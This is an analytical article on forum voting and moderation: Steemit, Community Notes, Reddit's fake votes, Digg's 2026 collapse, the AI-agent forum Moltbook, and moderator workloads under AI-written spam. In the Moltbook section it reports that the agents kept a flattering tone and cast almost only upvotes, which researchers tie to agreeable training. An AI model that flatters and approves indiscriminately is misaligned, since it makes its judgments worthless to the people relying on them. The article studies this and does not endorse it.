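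Steemit, a social site that runs on a blockchain called Steem, weights each vote by how many coins the voter holds, so splitting 1,000 coins among 1,000 fake accounts adds no influence. But anyone can buy influence by buying coins, and a rich member can outvote thousands of others.

Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues (2018), in *A Puff of Steem*, tested this design with a mathematical model. In the first part of their analysis, they assumed that everyone votes honestly and defined the best post as the one with the highest total approval when each person counts equally. They proved that whenever members hold different numbers of coins, some sets of opinions will put the wrong post first.

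Even when members have equal holdings, voting is guaranteed to put posts in the right order only if the list is short. Each full-strength vote uses about 2% of a member's voting power, which takes roughly 2 hours and 25 minutes to recover. Voting on a post closes after seven days, so a member has time for only 70 full-strength votes. With more posts than that, some votes are weaker only because of when people cast them, and the wrong post can come first. In a simulation with 300 honest voters and 100 posts, only the top three ended up in the right order. Rationing makes votes harder to waste, but it adds to the shortage of votes on a busy site.

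Kiayias and colleagues also simulated a ring of 1 to 100 selfish voters, who voted only for their own post, alongside 100 honest voters with equal holdings. Nobody liked the ring's post, which started at the bottom of a list of 100. The ring could raise it many places, and above a certain ring size, a few extra members damaged the ranking much more.

In the simulation, honest voters gave each post a random weight between 0 and 1, so an ordinary post received the equivalent of about 50 full votes, and nearly all posts received between 42 and 58. This suggests that a ring of 40 members voting at full strength would hardly move its post, while a ring of 60 would probably take it to the top. Opinions and holdings on Steemit are much less even than in the simulation, but the simulation shows why a site might see little effect from a ring until it is almost large enough to win.

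### Agreement between opposed raters

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, gives the most weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The software then looks for numbers that best predict all the ratings with this formula:

> predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

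The software infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, placing people who tend to agree close together. When a note appeals mostly to one side, the last part of the formula accounts for its good ratings as a result of shared viewpoint. The software uses viewpoint to account for as much of the ratings as possible before raising a note's helpfulness score, which mainly determines whether the note appears publicly.

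Suppose 50 people on one side rate a note helpful and ten on the other side rate it unhelpful. The note's average rating is high, but its helpfulness score stays low because the raters' viewpoints explain the split. A note that eight people on each side find helpful can score higher with far fewer ratings. Fake accounts that all vote with one side would therefore add little to a note's score, and so would brigades and partisan voting rings made up of real people.

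The main weakness is how many ratings this takes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, compared notes from February to May 2026. Only 9.0% of notes by people reached the "helpful" status needed to appear publicly, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI and 1.8% of "collaborative" notes, which X's language model Grok drafts and then revises after feedback from users.

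The system scores a collaborative note only after it has at least five ratings, and the median collaborative note had only five raters, compared with 12 for AI-written notes and 23 for human-written ones. De and colleagues consider the lack of ratings a major reason collaborative notes do badly, though these notes also score lower for helpfulness. A forum where half the posts get no votes would have too few votes to find agreement between opposed groups on most posts.

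The method also needs groups that disagree consistently. Political posts often divide people this way, but advice about a dripping tap probably doesn't. On a subject where one side is wrong, requiring agreement from both sides can keep a correct note from appearing. Biased raters can also manipulate the system, according to 2025 research by Truong and colleagues, cited by De and colleagues.

### The votes Reddit revokes

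Reddit finds and removes nearly 2 million fake votes every day, according to PPC Land, which took the figure from a post by Steve Huffman in June 2026. Vote manipulation is therefore common on the site.

The figure doesn't show how many fake votes Reddit misses. If it catches 90%, about 220,000 a day get through, and if it catches half, 2 million do. An increase in revoked votes could mean better detection or more fake votes. Some revoked votes may also be genuine. Hacker News's software, for example, mistook genuine votes on Shirriff's article for an organised campaign.

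The harm from missed votes depends on where they are cast as well as how many there are. If 220,000 votes were spread evenly across the site, they would hardly change anything, but in groups of ten they could raise 22,000 new posts from a score of 1 to 11. Under the old hot rule, that increase ranked a post as if it were about 13 hours newer.

How quickly Reddit revokes fake votes also matters. If it takes an hour, the votes may already have lifted a post to where thousands of people can see it. Some of those people will upvote it, and Reddit has no reason to revoke their votes, because they are real.

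## Digg and Moltbook, two sites where votes stopped measuring quality

Reddit can miss many fake votes a day and still function because so many real people vote there, but a new site doesn't have that protection. Digg reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed two months later, after its chief executive decided its votes could not be trusted. Moltbook, which also launched in January, reserved posting and voting for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own.

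### Digg's two months

Kevin Rose founded Digg in 2004 and bought it back in March 2025 with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. Digiday reported in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian teams with Kevin Rose to resurrect Digg* that they planned a "community-first" site that would use AI to improve moderation. After months of private testing, the site opened to everyone on 14 January 2026, TechSpot (2026) reported. It worked much like Reddit, with communities and up and down votes. Anyone with a free account could post and vote, according to Popular Science's *Digg is back to take on Reddit, and you can use it*.

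Spammers arrived at Digg within hours. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that the spammers had noticed that Digg's links still carried weight with Google. Search engines treat a link from an established site as a sign that the linked page is worth showing, so a spammer could profit from a link on Digg even if no member clicked on it. Downvotes do little against this spam because a post at the bottom of the page still contains its link. The site has to remove the post or mark its links so that search engines ignore them. Mezzell did not say whether Digg marked its links.

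Digg used its own tools and outside vendors' software to ban tens of thousands of accounts, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough". In Mezzell's view, a community site whose votes and comments can't be trusted has lost its foundation. Digg closed the site in mid-March and cut its staff heavily. A member complained on the blog Set Side B that everyone's posts, comments and votes had vanished without warning.

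### Bots or too few members

Mezzell also attributed the closure to Digg underestimating how attached people were to their existing communities elsewhere, and said being an alternative to the big sites was "a race we were never going to win". The Daily Dot quoted a post on X about the staff cuts that blamed a lack of "product-market fit", meaning that too few people wanted what Digg offered. Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) cited both bots and a struggle to gain traction.

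A company has reason to blame bots rather than a lack of interest, which is more embarrassing. But Mezzell acknowledged both problems, and some people did join. *You Digg?*, by a fan of the original Digg who joined in January, describes an active community, though one person's impression is little evidence of how many people used the site.

The two explanations are hard to separate because each problem makes the other worse. Suppose 500 fake accounts survive the bans and all vote on the same post. Under the limit on fake voters, more than 1,000 honest people would have to vote on that post to guarantee a sound result. A popular post on Reddit can get that many votes, but few posts on a two-month-old site will. A site with few members is therefore vulnerable to a number of bots that would have little effect on a larger one. The bots then fill the site with spam, and more members leave.

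Mezzell claims that bots now make up a meaningful part of the internet's population. Set Side B objects that this may be true of the accounts that post, but most people online only read. That is a fair point about the internet, but it doesn't help a site that ranks by votes, because people who only read don't vote.

Digg has released no voting data, so outsiders can't tell how much damage the fake votes did. They don't know how many votes the banned accounts cast, whether those votes put bad posts on the front page, or how many honest members Digg banned by mistake. The tens of thousands of banned accounts could be a small fraction of the total or most of it. The search-ranking motive also explains the spam posts better than it explains the fake votes, since a spammer who only wants to post a link doesn't need upvotes.

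The bot problem was probably real, but Digg might have failed without it. Weekly voter counts, with and without the banned accounts, would largely settle whether bots were the cause. If the number of honest voters was growing until the spam got worse, bots would be the better explanation, but if it was falling from the first week, they may only have made Digg fail sooner.

In May 2026 Digg returned as a news aggregator with Rose as chief executive. It started with AI news, and Rose promised to add other subjects, according to Gizmodo. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reported that the site used the network of connections on X to choose the 1,000 people it follows in AI research, investing and media. A spammer can't get onto that list just by opening an account. But the list also excludes nearly everyone who might have voted on the old site, and it works only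 for subjects that have a thousand well-known people to follow.

### How agents take part in Moltbook

Moltbook copies Reddit's design, including communities, votes and karma. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. Every 30 minutes, an agent downloads a checklist called heartbeat.md from Moltbook and follows its steps, which are to look at the feed, perhaps comment on a post and perhaps write one of its own. A reference file, skill.md, describes what else the agent can do.

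Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 40 days of activity, from 27 January to 9 March 2026:

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |

Moltbook's agents wrote about two posts or comments for every upvote they cast. Even if they had spread their comment upvotes at random, 88% of comments would have received none, so the shortage of votes explains most of the 97.3% of comments that had no upvotes.

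The figures for posts seem less unusual when compared with those for human forums. Reddit's general community, r/reddit.com, also averaged 2.4 votes per post in March 2009, not counting automatic votes, and 70% of its posts got none. By that measure, Moltbook's agents spread their votes more widely than people did.

The scarcity of downvotes is much more unusual. On posts, downvotes came to about 0.6% of upvotes, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues put them at 10–20% of all votes on Reddit. A low score therefore doesn't show whether voters disliked a post or never saw it, as with stories on Hacker News.

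### Length as a test of quality

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's votes "carry no signal". Their main evidence is that a post's word count had a correlation of only 0.063 with its upvotes, which means that length accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in upvotes. Whether a post contained a link accounted for even less of it.

But length is a poor measure of quality, especially when a language model can produce 500 words almost as easily as 50. It might have been more worrying if upvotes had closely followed length, because agents could then have gained votes by padding their posts.

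Despite the low correlation, the longest posts in the same data were much more likely than the shortest to get a response. Only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer received any comment or upvote, compared with 84.8% of posts with 500 words or more. A correlation can miss such a pattern when votes are very uneven, and here the median post had no upvotes while the top one had 7,858.

Many of the posts without votes may have deserved none. The largest community, m/general, held 63.4% of all posts, and 64.1% of those were automated commands to create cryptocurrency tokens, or about two fifths of all posts on the site. If agents mostly ignored these commands, voting helped filter out some low-quality posts.

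Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier based on 44,376 posts labelled by people to find the ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material. These accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, or 368 upvotes for each downvote, compared with 163 for each downvote across all posts on the site. Downvotes were so rare everywhere that these figures show agents hardly ever penalised anyone, rather than that they preferred harmful content.

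A better test would have people rate a sample of posts without seeing their scores, then compare those ratings with the votes, adjusting for how many agents saw each post. Zerhoudi and colleagues did not do this. They found that votes were scarce and almost entirely positive, but their data can't show whether the agents chose well when they did vote.

### Commenting was on the checklist, voting was not

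According to the researchers, votes were missing because agents follow the checklist and largely ignore advice elsewhere. Commenting was on the checklist from the start. The reference file included advice to upvote helpful posts, but voting wasn't on the checklist until about 1 March. The researchers explain other odd behaviour the same way. For example, 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and until March the checklist didn't include looking for replies.

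This probably explains a good deal, especially the speed and number of comments. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post. But it can't explain everything, because agents cast about four million upvotes, most of them before the checklist included voting.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe commenting and upvoting as "completely decoupled", but their own totals contradict this. Their figures for posts with comments, posts with upvotes and posts with neither imply that about 80% of posts with comments also had upvotes, compared with 23% of posts without comments. Agents evidently did vote on many of the posts that got their attention, but they rarely voted on each other's comments.

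### What changed with the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to Moltbook's instructions in copies saved by the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. They compared the site's activity before and after each change, using a week on either side where they could.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
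| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limit of 3 posts and 20 comments in an agent's first 24 hours | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam from 8.3% to 15.6% |
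| About 1 March | A new checklist that tells agents to upvote what they enjoy and not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

The change on 5 February shows how quickly a site can get more posts than its users have attention for. Agents visited more often and had more chances to comment, but the number of posts grew faster, so most got no comments.

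The researchers conclude that firm limits work but gentle advice does not, though their evidence is weaker than it looks. New agents did far less on their first day after the limits of 8 February, but that week also brought a huge wave of automated posts, with up to 148,897 a day on 11 and 12 February while comments fell below 10,000. Many of the new agents may have been programs that would not have commented even without the limits. New agents also averaged 3.57 posts on their first day despite a limit of three, so either the limit had gaps or the study's "first day" did not match the 24 hours the rule covered.

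The ban on cryptocurrency promotion is just as hard to assess. Cryptocurrency posts in m/general fell by 83%, but other posts there fell by about 79% over the same period, so the ban can explain only a small part of the drop. The cryptocurrency share fell to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, then rose to 53.1% the week after.

The new checklist in March included an instruction to upvote, so it came closest to a direct test of the explanation for the missing votes. More than 95% of comments still got no upvotes, and the share of posts with at least one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The number of posts had also halved, which should have left more votes for each. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, too few to rule out a slower effect. The largest change followed the advice not to post for the sake of it, which suggests that where an instruction appears matters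 more than whether it is a firm rule.

AI agents rarely voted on comments, so none of this shows that they can't judge posts. But getting them to vote more might not be enough. The new instruction asked only for upvotes, and the agents' tone stayed flattering after every change to the instructions, which the researchers attribute to the way developers train language models to be agreeable. If agents upvoted nearly everything they read, posts would have plenty of votes, but the ranking would still be a poor measure of quality.

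### Eight months of Moltbook

In a second study of Moltbook, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) covered a much longer period, analysing nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the launch to 6 October. They emphasise how much the agents resemble people. For example, a few posts attract most of the comments, and interest in a post fades at roughly the rate seen on Twitter.

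Voting is one of the main exceptions. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments as another has about ten times as many upvotes on average. On Moltbook it has only about six times as many:

> average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible explanations: large discussions might attract more downvotes, votes might depend on the author's standing, voting might stop before commenting does, or arguments might draw replies without approval. None accounted for the pattern, and its cause remains unknown. The missing checklist step doesn't explain it either. They point out that agents that were simply less inclined to vote would give fewer upvotes to large and small discussions alike, which would leave the exponent at 1.

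On other points, the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. De Marzo and colleagues found at least one upvote on 86% of the posts that had comments, close to the 80% implied by the earlier data. Their longer record, which excludes posts flooded with spam, has 13.5 million votes on about 4.2 million posts, or 3.2 votes per post, up from 2.4 in the first 40 days. The new instruction to upvote may have contributed to this increase, and so may the drop in activity, to about 10,000 new posts a day by October. Downvotes remained very rare, at 0.31% of all votes.

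Spam may account for many of the 97.3% of comments that had no upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that bots had flooded 0.8% of posts with repetitive comments, which made up about half of all the comments the researchers had stored. Zerhoudi and colleagues did not exclude such threads from their vote counts. If the flooding was as heavy in the first 40 days, many of the comments without upvotes were copies of the same message, which voters had no good reason to upvote.

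### Who controlled the agents

Moltbook may also have had a problem with fake accounts. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which traced the site's 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 per person. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them to just one agent each, and ruled out bot farms.

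The two findings cover different groups, because most registered agents never posted or commented. But an X account is weak proof of a separate person. Of the linked accounts, 98.8% still had the default profile picture and the median account had no followers, so one person could have opened many of them.

Karma would not have helped identify trustworthy voters. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. Four posts that each matched the site's record of 7,858 upvotes would have earned only about 31,000 points. Zerhoudi and colleagues think the top accounts received their karma from outside the normal voting system, though they don't establish how.

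### The conditions each site broke

Going by Mezzell's description, Digg failed the third condition, that fake accounts cast few of the votes. It also failed the fourth, because its staff and software could not remove fake accounts as fast as they arrived. If Digg had too few members to begin with, it was already failing the first condition, that each post gets enough honest votes, and a modest number of bots could have spoiled its rankings.

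Moltbook failed to meet the first condition most clearly in its comments. Strictly speaking, it had no honest voters, since none of the accounts were meant to be people. But even if each agent is counted as an honest voter, there was only about one upvote for every eight comments. Moltbook may also have failed to meet the third condition. The second condition, that voters can judge what they read, remains untested there.

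## How much work moderators can do, and what large communities report

Digg had paid staff to deal with fake accounts, but most forums leave this kind of work to volunteers, who fit it around jobs and families. One can estimate when a team will fall behind from how many posts arrive, how much time the volunteers have and how long each decision takes.

### When a backlog starts to grow

A team's capacity is the number of decisions it can make in a day:

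> capacity = moderators × minutes each gives per day ÷ minutes per decision

Suppose 20 moderators each work 30 minutes a day and a decision takes one minute on average. They can clear 600 items a day. If 800 arrive a day, the backlog grows by 200 a day and reaches 6,000 after 30 days. If the moderators review the oldest items first, by then they will reach a new item about ten days after it arrives.

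Ten days is too long for most posts to wait for review. A reported insult stays visible the whole time, and a good post that a filter held by mistake stays hidden until the discussion is over. Under Reddit's old hot rule, no realistic score could make up for a post being ten days old.

A backlog also remains after its cause has ended. If arrivals fell to 500 a day, the team could handle only 100 old items a day and would need two months to clear the 6,000. A weekend spam attack can therefore keep a busy team behind for weeks.

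The time per decision matters as much as the number of items. If every item were suspected AI text that took three minutes to check, the same 20 people would clear only 200 a day. In the next table, 500 items arrive each day, and only some take three minutes while the rest take one. The team could handle 500 with time to spare if every item took one minute.

| Share of items that take three minutes | Average minutes per item | Capacity per day | Backlog after 30 days |
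|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 600 | None |
| 10% | 1.2 | 500 | None, but no time to spare |
| 25% | 1.5 | 400 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 200 | 9,000 |

A forum can therefore build up a backlog without receiving any extra posts, if a quarter of them become harder to judge.

Recruiting more moderators helps less than the formula suggests, because two people may work on the same item without knowing it. Nearly three quarters of the moderators Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed had experienced this. Most said it was rare, but it was more common in large teams. One moderator whose team "almost always" had a backlog said it happened often and wasted time.

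Few teams would let a list grow to 9,000 items. They can keep it short by approving items in bulk, switching off a filter or ignoring some reports, but then more of their decisions are wrong.

### Why checking costs more than writing

Writing a long answer used to take more time than moderating it. Someone who made up a 300-word guide to fixing a dripping tap might have spent 15 minutes on it, and a moderator could read it in little more than a minute. A language model can now write the guide in seconds, but a moderator still needs the same amount of time to read it.

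Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where people answer history questions in depth, said that members could post AI text very quickly but that it was "a lot slower for people to assess it". Moderators had to read each answer to the end, and AI answers tended to be long.

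Most of the moderators looked for telltale phrases or patterns. Some also compared the writing with the person's other comments, looked at the account's age and history, or checked the facts. Six pasted suspicious text into AI detectors, but they knew the results were unreliable. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a community for short fiction, had tested one that flagged every poem as AI-written.

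A mistaken accusation can drive away an honest member, which is another reason to go slowly. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, said the team might watch an account for a while before banning it. Moderators may then have to check the account several times to make a single decision.

Checking 200 AI-written replies at three minutes each would take ten hours, which is all the time the 20 moderators have between them each day. The spammer might have spent ten minutes setting up a program to post them. One ban would deal with the replies if they all came from one account, but a careful spammer would spread them over many.

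### The hours Reddit's volunteers work

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimates that Reddit's moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. It values this work at $3.4 million a year, about 3% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. This assumes $20 an hour, the median rate advertised by American content moderators on the freelance site Upwork. At the rates of freelancers in the Philippines, the same work would be worth as little as $1 million a year.

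The estimate comes from the private moderation logs of 126 communities, which record each action and the time it finished. If a moderator finished two actions within 60 seconds of each other, Li and colleagues counted the gap as the time spent on the later one. For longer gaps, they could not tell when the moderator had resumed work, so they used that moderator's median time for the same type of action. They then used a statistical model to extend the results to the 21,522 people they identified as active moderators. A check with a different method gave a range of 359 to 611 hours.

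The total averages only 78 seconds a day per active moderator, but the busiest 10% in the sample did 68% of the work, each spending between 3 and 40 minutes a day. By this measure, a team of 20 people who each give half an hour a day would be exceptionally hard-working.

Teams that depend on one or two people are also fragile. In a companion study of the same logs, *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), Li, Hecht and Chancellor found that a single moderator performed 72% of all the actions in one large news community. If that person took a holiday, most of the team's usual work would go undone unless the others did more.

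Moderators' own estimates of their hours are much higher than those based on logs. In the survey by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 34 of the 110 moderators said they spent more than ten hours a week on the work, including 14 who spent more than 20. Participants were recruited through forums about moderating, so they were probably keener than average, and people may overestimate their own hours. But the logs also leave out work such as replying to members' messages, discussions within the team and reading posts that need no action.

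The 60-second limit undercounts the time spent on slow decisions in particular. If a moderator spends three minutes looking through someone's history before removing a comment, Li and colleagues would count the removal as taking that moderator's typical time, which can't be more than a minute and is probably much less. If AI text made decisions slower, a repeat of the study could miss most of the extra work. The figure of 466 hours is best treated as a minimum, as Li and colleagues intended, and it predates ChatGPT by two years.

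### How much rule-breaking stays up

A team can keep its list of posts to review short and still miss most of what breaks the rules, because posts reach the list only if someone reports them or software catches them. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) studied 97 of Reddit's most popular communities and eight norms that nearly all of them enforced, such as those against personal attacks, bigotry and links to pornography. They estimated that moderators removed 4.86% of the comments that broke one of these norms in 2016–17, and 10.54% in December 2020.

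To find comments that moderators had missed, the researchers trained a classifier for each community on the comments it had removed. A comment became a candidate for human review if at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would have removed it. Three paid annotators judged a sample of these candidates by majority vote and found that about one in five broke a norm. The researchers also read a sample of the comments that the classifiers had not flagged, and about 1% broke a norm. After allowing for both kinds of error, they estimated that 6.25% of the comments still online in 2016–17 were violations, and 4.28% in December 2020.

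Moderators may never have seen these comments. The annotators needed about ten seconds per comment, and the 97 communities had roughly 253 million comments over the 11 months of the earlier period. At that rate, reading every comment once would have taken about 2,100 hours a day, more than four times the minimum that Li and colleagues estimated for moderators across all of Reddit a few years later.

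Moderators probably remove a larger share of the violations that are easy to find. In 2016–17 they removed about 35% of comments with pornographic links, but only 4% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs and 4% of inflammatory political claims. Software can recognise a link to a known pornographic site, but moderators usually have to read a political insult in context to judge it.

Communities with more moderators per comment had fewer violations left online. This fits the capacity formula, but it doesn't prove that extra moderators were the cause, because communities that recruit large teams may also have stricter rules and better-behaved members. The subject also makes a difference. An estimated 14.5% of the comments left up in r/politics broke a norm, compared with 0.9% in r/AskHistorians.

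Voting made up for only part of the work moderators left undone. In the 2020 sample, norm-breaking comments had an average score of about 6, half the average for all comments, but readers did not vote most of them out of sight.

Moderators probably left some of the violations up on purpose. The eight norms include rules against vulgarity, which some communities welcome, and against criticising moderators or attacking Reddit itself, which a relaxed community might allow. The study left out spam, AI-written text and posts that are merely dull, so its removal rates don't apply to them. Moderators and their software probably catch a larger share of ordinary spam, because it tends to be repetitive, and a smaller share of AI text, because it can look like a person's comment.

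### What Reddit's removal totals include

Reddit publishes removal figures twice a year. The Reddit employee ailewu reported in *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates* that members created 2.2 billion posts and comments between July and December 2025. Moderators and site staff removed more than 150 million of these, or about one in 15. Moderators made over 52% of the removals, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*.

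These figures imply that moderators removed at least 78 million items in six months, or about 424,000 a day. At ten seconds each, that would take nearly 1,200 hours a day. But the total includes removals by AutoModerator, according to Reddit's *Transparency Report 2020*. Reddit says that in the first half of 2023, AutoModerator made close to 72% of moderators' removals without needing a user report.

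If that share still held in late 2025, people would have removed about 119,000 items a day, which would take 330 hours at ten seconds each. The total could be lower, because many communities run other bots whose removals may count as human ones. It could also be higher, because the ten-second figure is how long an annotator took to label a comment, and a moderator may take longer to decide what to do about one.

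Reddit's totals don't clearly show whether AI has given moderators more to remove. Moderators and staff removed over 158 million items in the first half of 2025, according to TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright, so there is no sign of a large increase in the second half. Comparisons with earlier years are risky because Reddit has changed what it counts as content. It reported removing 3.7% of all content in the second half of 2023, about half the rate in late 2025, but it then counted private messages and chats, so the same number of removals made up a smaller share.

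The totals also combine very different kinds of work. Spam made up 67.7% of removals by staff in the second half of 2023. Copyright removals make up little of the total. Reddit removed 258,855 items after copyright complaints in the first half of 2026, according to Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*.

More seriously, a count of removals does not show how many items were still waiting for review, or for how long. If removals fell by a tenth next year, members might have posted less junk, or moderators might have fallen behind.

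### Many quick removals and a few slow decisions

One could argue that moderators are under less pressure than these totals suggest, because software can remove obvious junk in bulk and never gets tired. The logs that Li, Hecht and Chancellor collected support this up to a point. Bots performed 73% of all logged actions and about three quarters of removals. But the logs also record approvals, which removal totals leave out:

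| Actions per day in 126 communities | Bots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 4,508 | 1,477 |
| Posts removed | 2,714 | 821 |
| Comments approved | 43 | 1,017 |
| Posts approved | 175 | 1,159 |

Human moderators approved almost as many items as they removed, so counting only removals misses nearly half of these decisions. Some approvals were needed only because a bot had removed something acceptable. In one community, AutoModerator removed about 90% of all comments. Moderators still had to read them to decide which to restore, but automation kept bad comments hidden until someone had reviewed them.

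Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied which decisions moderators reverse, using 4.3 million logged actions from 24 communities over the five years up to November 2022. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposite decisions about the same comment or post. When a bot made the first decision and a person made the last, the usual pattern was a removal followed directly by an approval.

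It is less clear how often bots are involved. By one of the study's counts, 46% of the actions in disputed cases belonged to cases involving a bot, while by another, a bot acted first or last in 92% of disputes. These figures measure slightly different things, but it is hard to see how both can be right. All the communities had chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

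Trolling and brigading were more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones, while the reverse was true of spam, bare links and formatting errors. A moderator can easily see that a post is missing a tag, but has to work out what the writer meant to recognise trolling. Suspected AI text similarly requires the moderator to work out how the writer produced it.

Slow cases can take up most of a moderator's time even when they are rare. One moderator told Bajpai and Chandrasekharan that clearing a queue of up to 150 items took less than ten minutes, or about four seconds each. Suppose 95 items out of 100 take four seconds each and the other five take three minutes each. The quick items take just over six minutes and the slow ones take 15, so 5% of the items account for 70% of the time. Software that handled every quick item would reduce the number of decisions by 95% but the time spent by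 only 30%.

Over 84% of the moderators in the survey at least sometimes left the queue to look for context, such as the rest of the conversation or the member's history. A few went further, including a moderator of a book community who described searching the web to check whether a cover belonged to a real book.

Some moderators clear the obvious cases first, which leaves a shorter list with a larger share of difficult cases. If the team of 20 with 500 arrivals a day, a quarter of which need three minutes, takes items in order, it has 3,000 left after 30 days, 750 of them slow. If it does the quick ones first, it has 1,500 left, all of them slow. The remaining work is 75 hours either way.

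Difficult cases may also wait because nobody wants to decide them. Some moderators in the survey admitted skipping reports they were unsure about and leaving them for a colleague. This is often sensible, since a hasty ban can be worse than a late one, but it works only if somebody eventually takes the case. Alipour and colleagues found that when one human moderator reversed another, the one who did so had been in the job an average of 51 days longer, which they interpret as experts correcting novices. That difference seems small for people who often moderate for years.

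Language models, such as the one in Reddit's Rules Hub, could in principle take over some of the slow cases. But when Alipour and colleagues tested language models on past cases, the models' answers matched the moderators' final decision less often when the case had been disputed. This is partly a limit of the test, because an answer that differed from the final decision may have matched the view of an overruled moderator. The result still suggests that software will take over the quick decisions first.

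### What moderators noticed after ChatGPT

Most of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed came from very large communities, and all came from communities that restricted AI text. Such rules were uncommon in the summer of 2023, when about 4% of communities with published rules in English mentioned AI in them, and 20% of the largest 1% did. The interviews are therefore a good guide to what worried moderators, but not to how common the problem was across Reddit.

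Three moderators said AI text had increased their workload, while seven said they saw less of it after their communities introduced rules. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency would have called AI text a top concern in early 2023 but thought the problem had since eased. The community had at first allowed AI text if the writer disclosed it, but many people didn't, and members decided to ban it.

A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said AI text was far from the team's most common reason for removing content, but called it the "most threatening concern" because it was hard to detect and disruptive. Moderators of five of the largest communities described attacks that often involved automated accounts posting large amounts of spam. The r/AskHistorians team had to ask Reddit's staff for help with bots that used ChatGPT.

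Rules against AI text probably did discourage some people, since a member who uses a model in good faith may stop after learning that the community objects. But moderators can report only the AI text they recognise. A moderator of r/news said, "There has to be a lot that we're missing." People who know about a ban also have a reason to hide their use of AI better.

A light moderation workload is weak evidence that a community has little AI text, because AI text that nobody suspects adds nothing to the workload. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed two moderators of r/changemyview and recorded a low level of concern about AI for both. The Zurich experiment began in that community a little over a year later, and the moderators did not know about it until the researchers told them.

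More recent impressions are more pessimistic but no more precise. A moderator of r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong, has guessed that up to half of submissions involve AI in some way. That could include anything from invented stories to true ones that the writer asked a model to tidy up. If moderators gave half of all submissions a three-minute check, the team of 20 would lose half its capacity. If they let most of them through, the backlog would not grow, but readers would spend more of their time judging conflicts that may be invented.

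### Stack Overflow's ban and the moderator strike

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT-written answers in December 2022, within a week of the program's release. Its moderators explained that the answers were easy to produce and tended to look good but were often wrong. People had posted thousands of them, and finding the errors often took a careful reader who knew the subject. The site already had a voting system for identifying bad answers, but its volunteers could not check the ChatGPT answers fast enough.

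Under the ban, moderators had to decide whether a model wrote an answer rather than whether the answer was correct. Checking whether code is correct can mean running it, but deciding whether a model wrote the explanation may take only a few minutes, especially if the same person has posted ten similar answers in an hour. The quicker test is less fair, because it catches correct answers written with a model's help and can catch people who write formally and used no AI.

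In May 2023 the company that runs the site told moderators to stop removing answers, in most cases, merely because they looked AI-written, saying that moderators were punishing too many innocent people. Many moderators replied that this would in practice allow nearly all AI text, and in June they went on strike. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strike to unclear AI policies and also mentions complaints from users who said that moderators had wrongly deleted their answers.

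With tests this unreliable, stricter enforcement removes more bad answers but also more honest ones. No policy could have avoided both errors, and each side was worried about a different one. But the company's position had a practical weakness, because it relied on volunteers to enforce a policy that many of them thought unworkable. The number of moderators in the capacity formula can drop suddenly if they stop trusting the people who run the site. The strike ended in August after the two sides negotiated new guidance on what counted as evidence of AI use.

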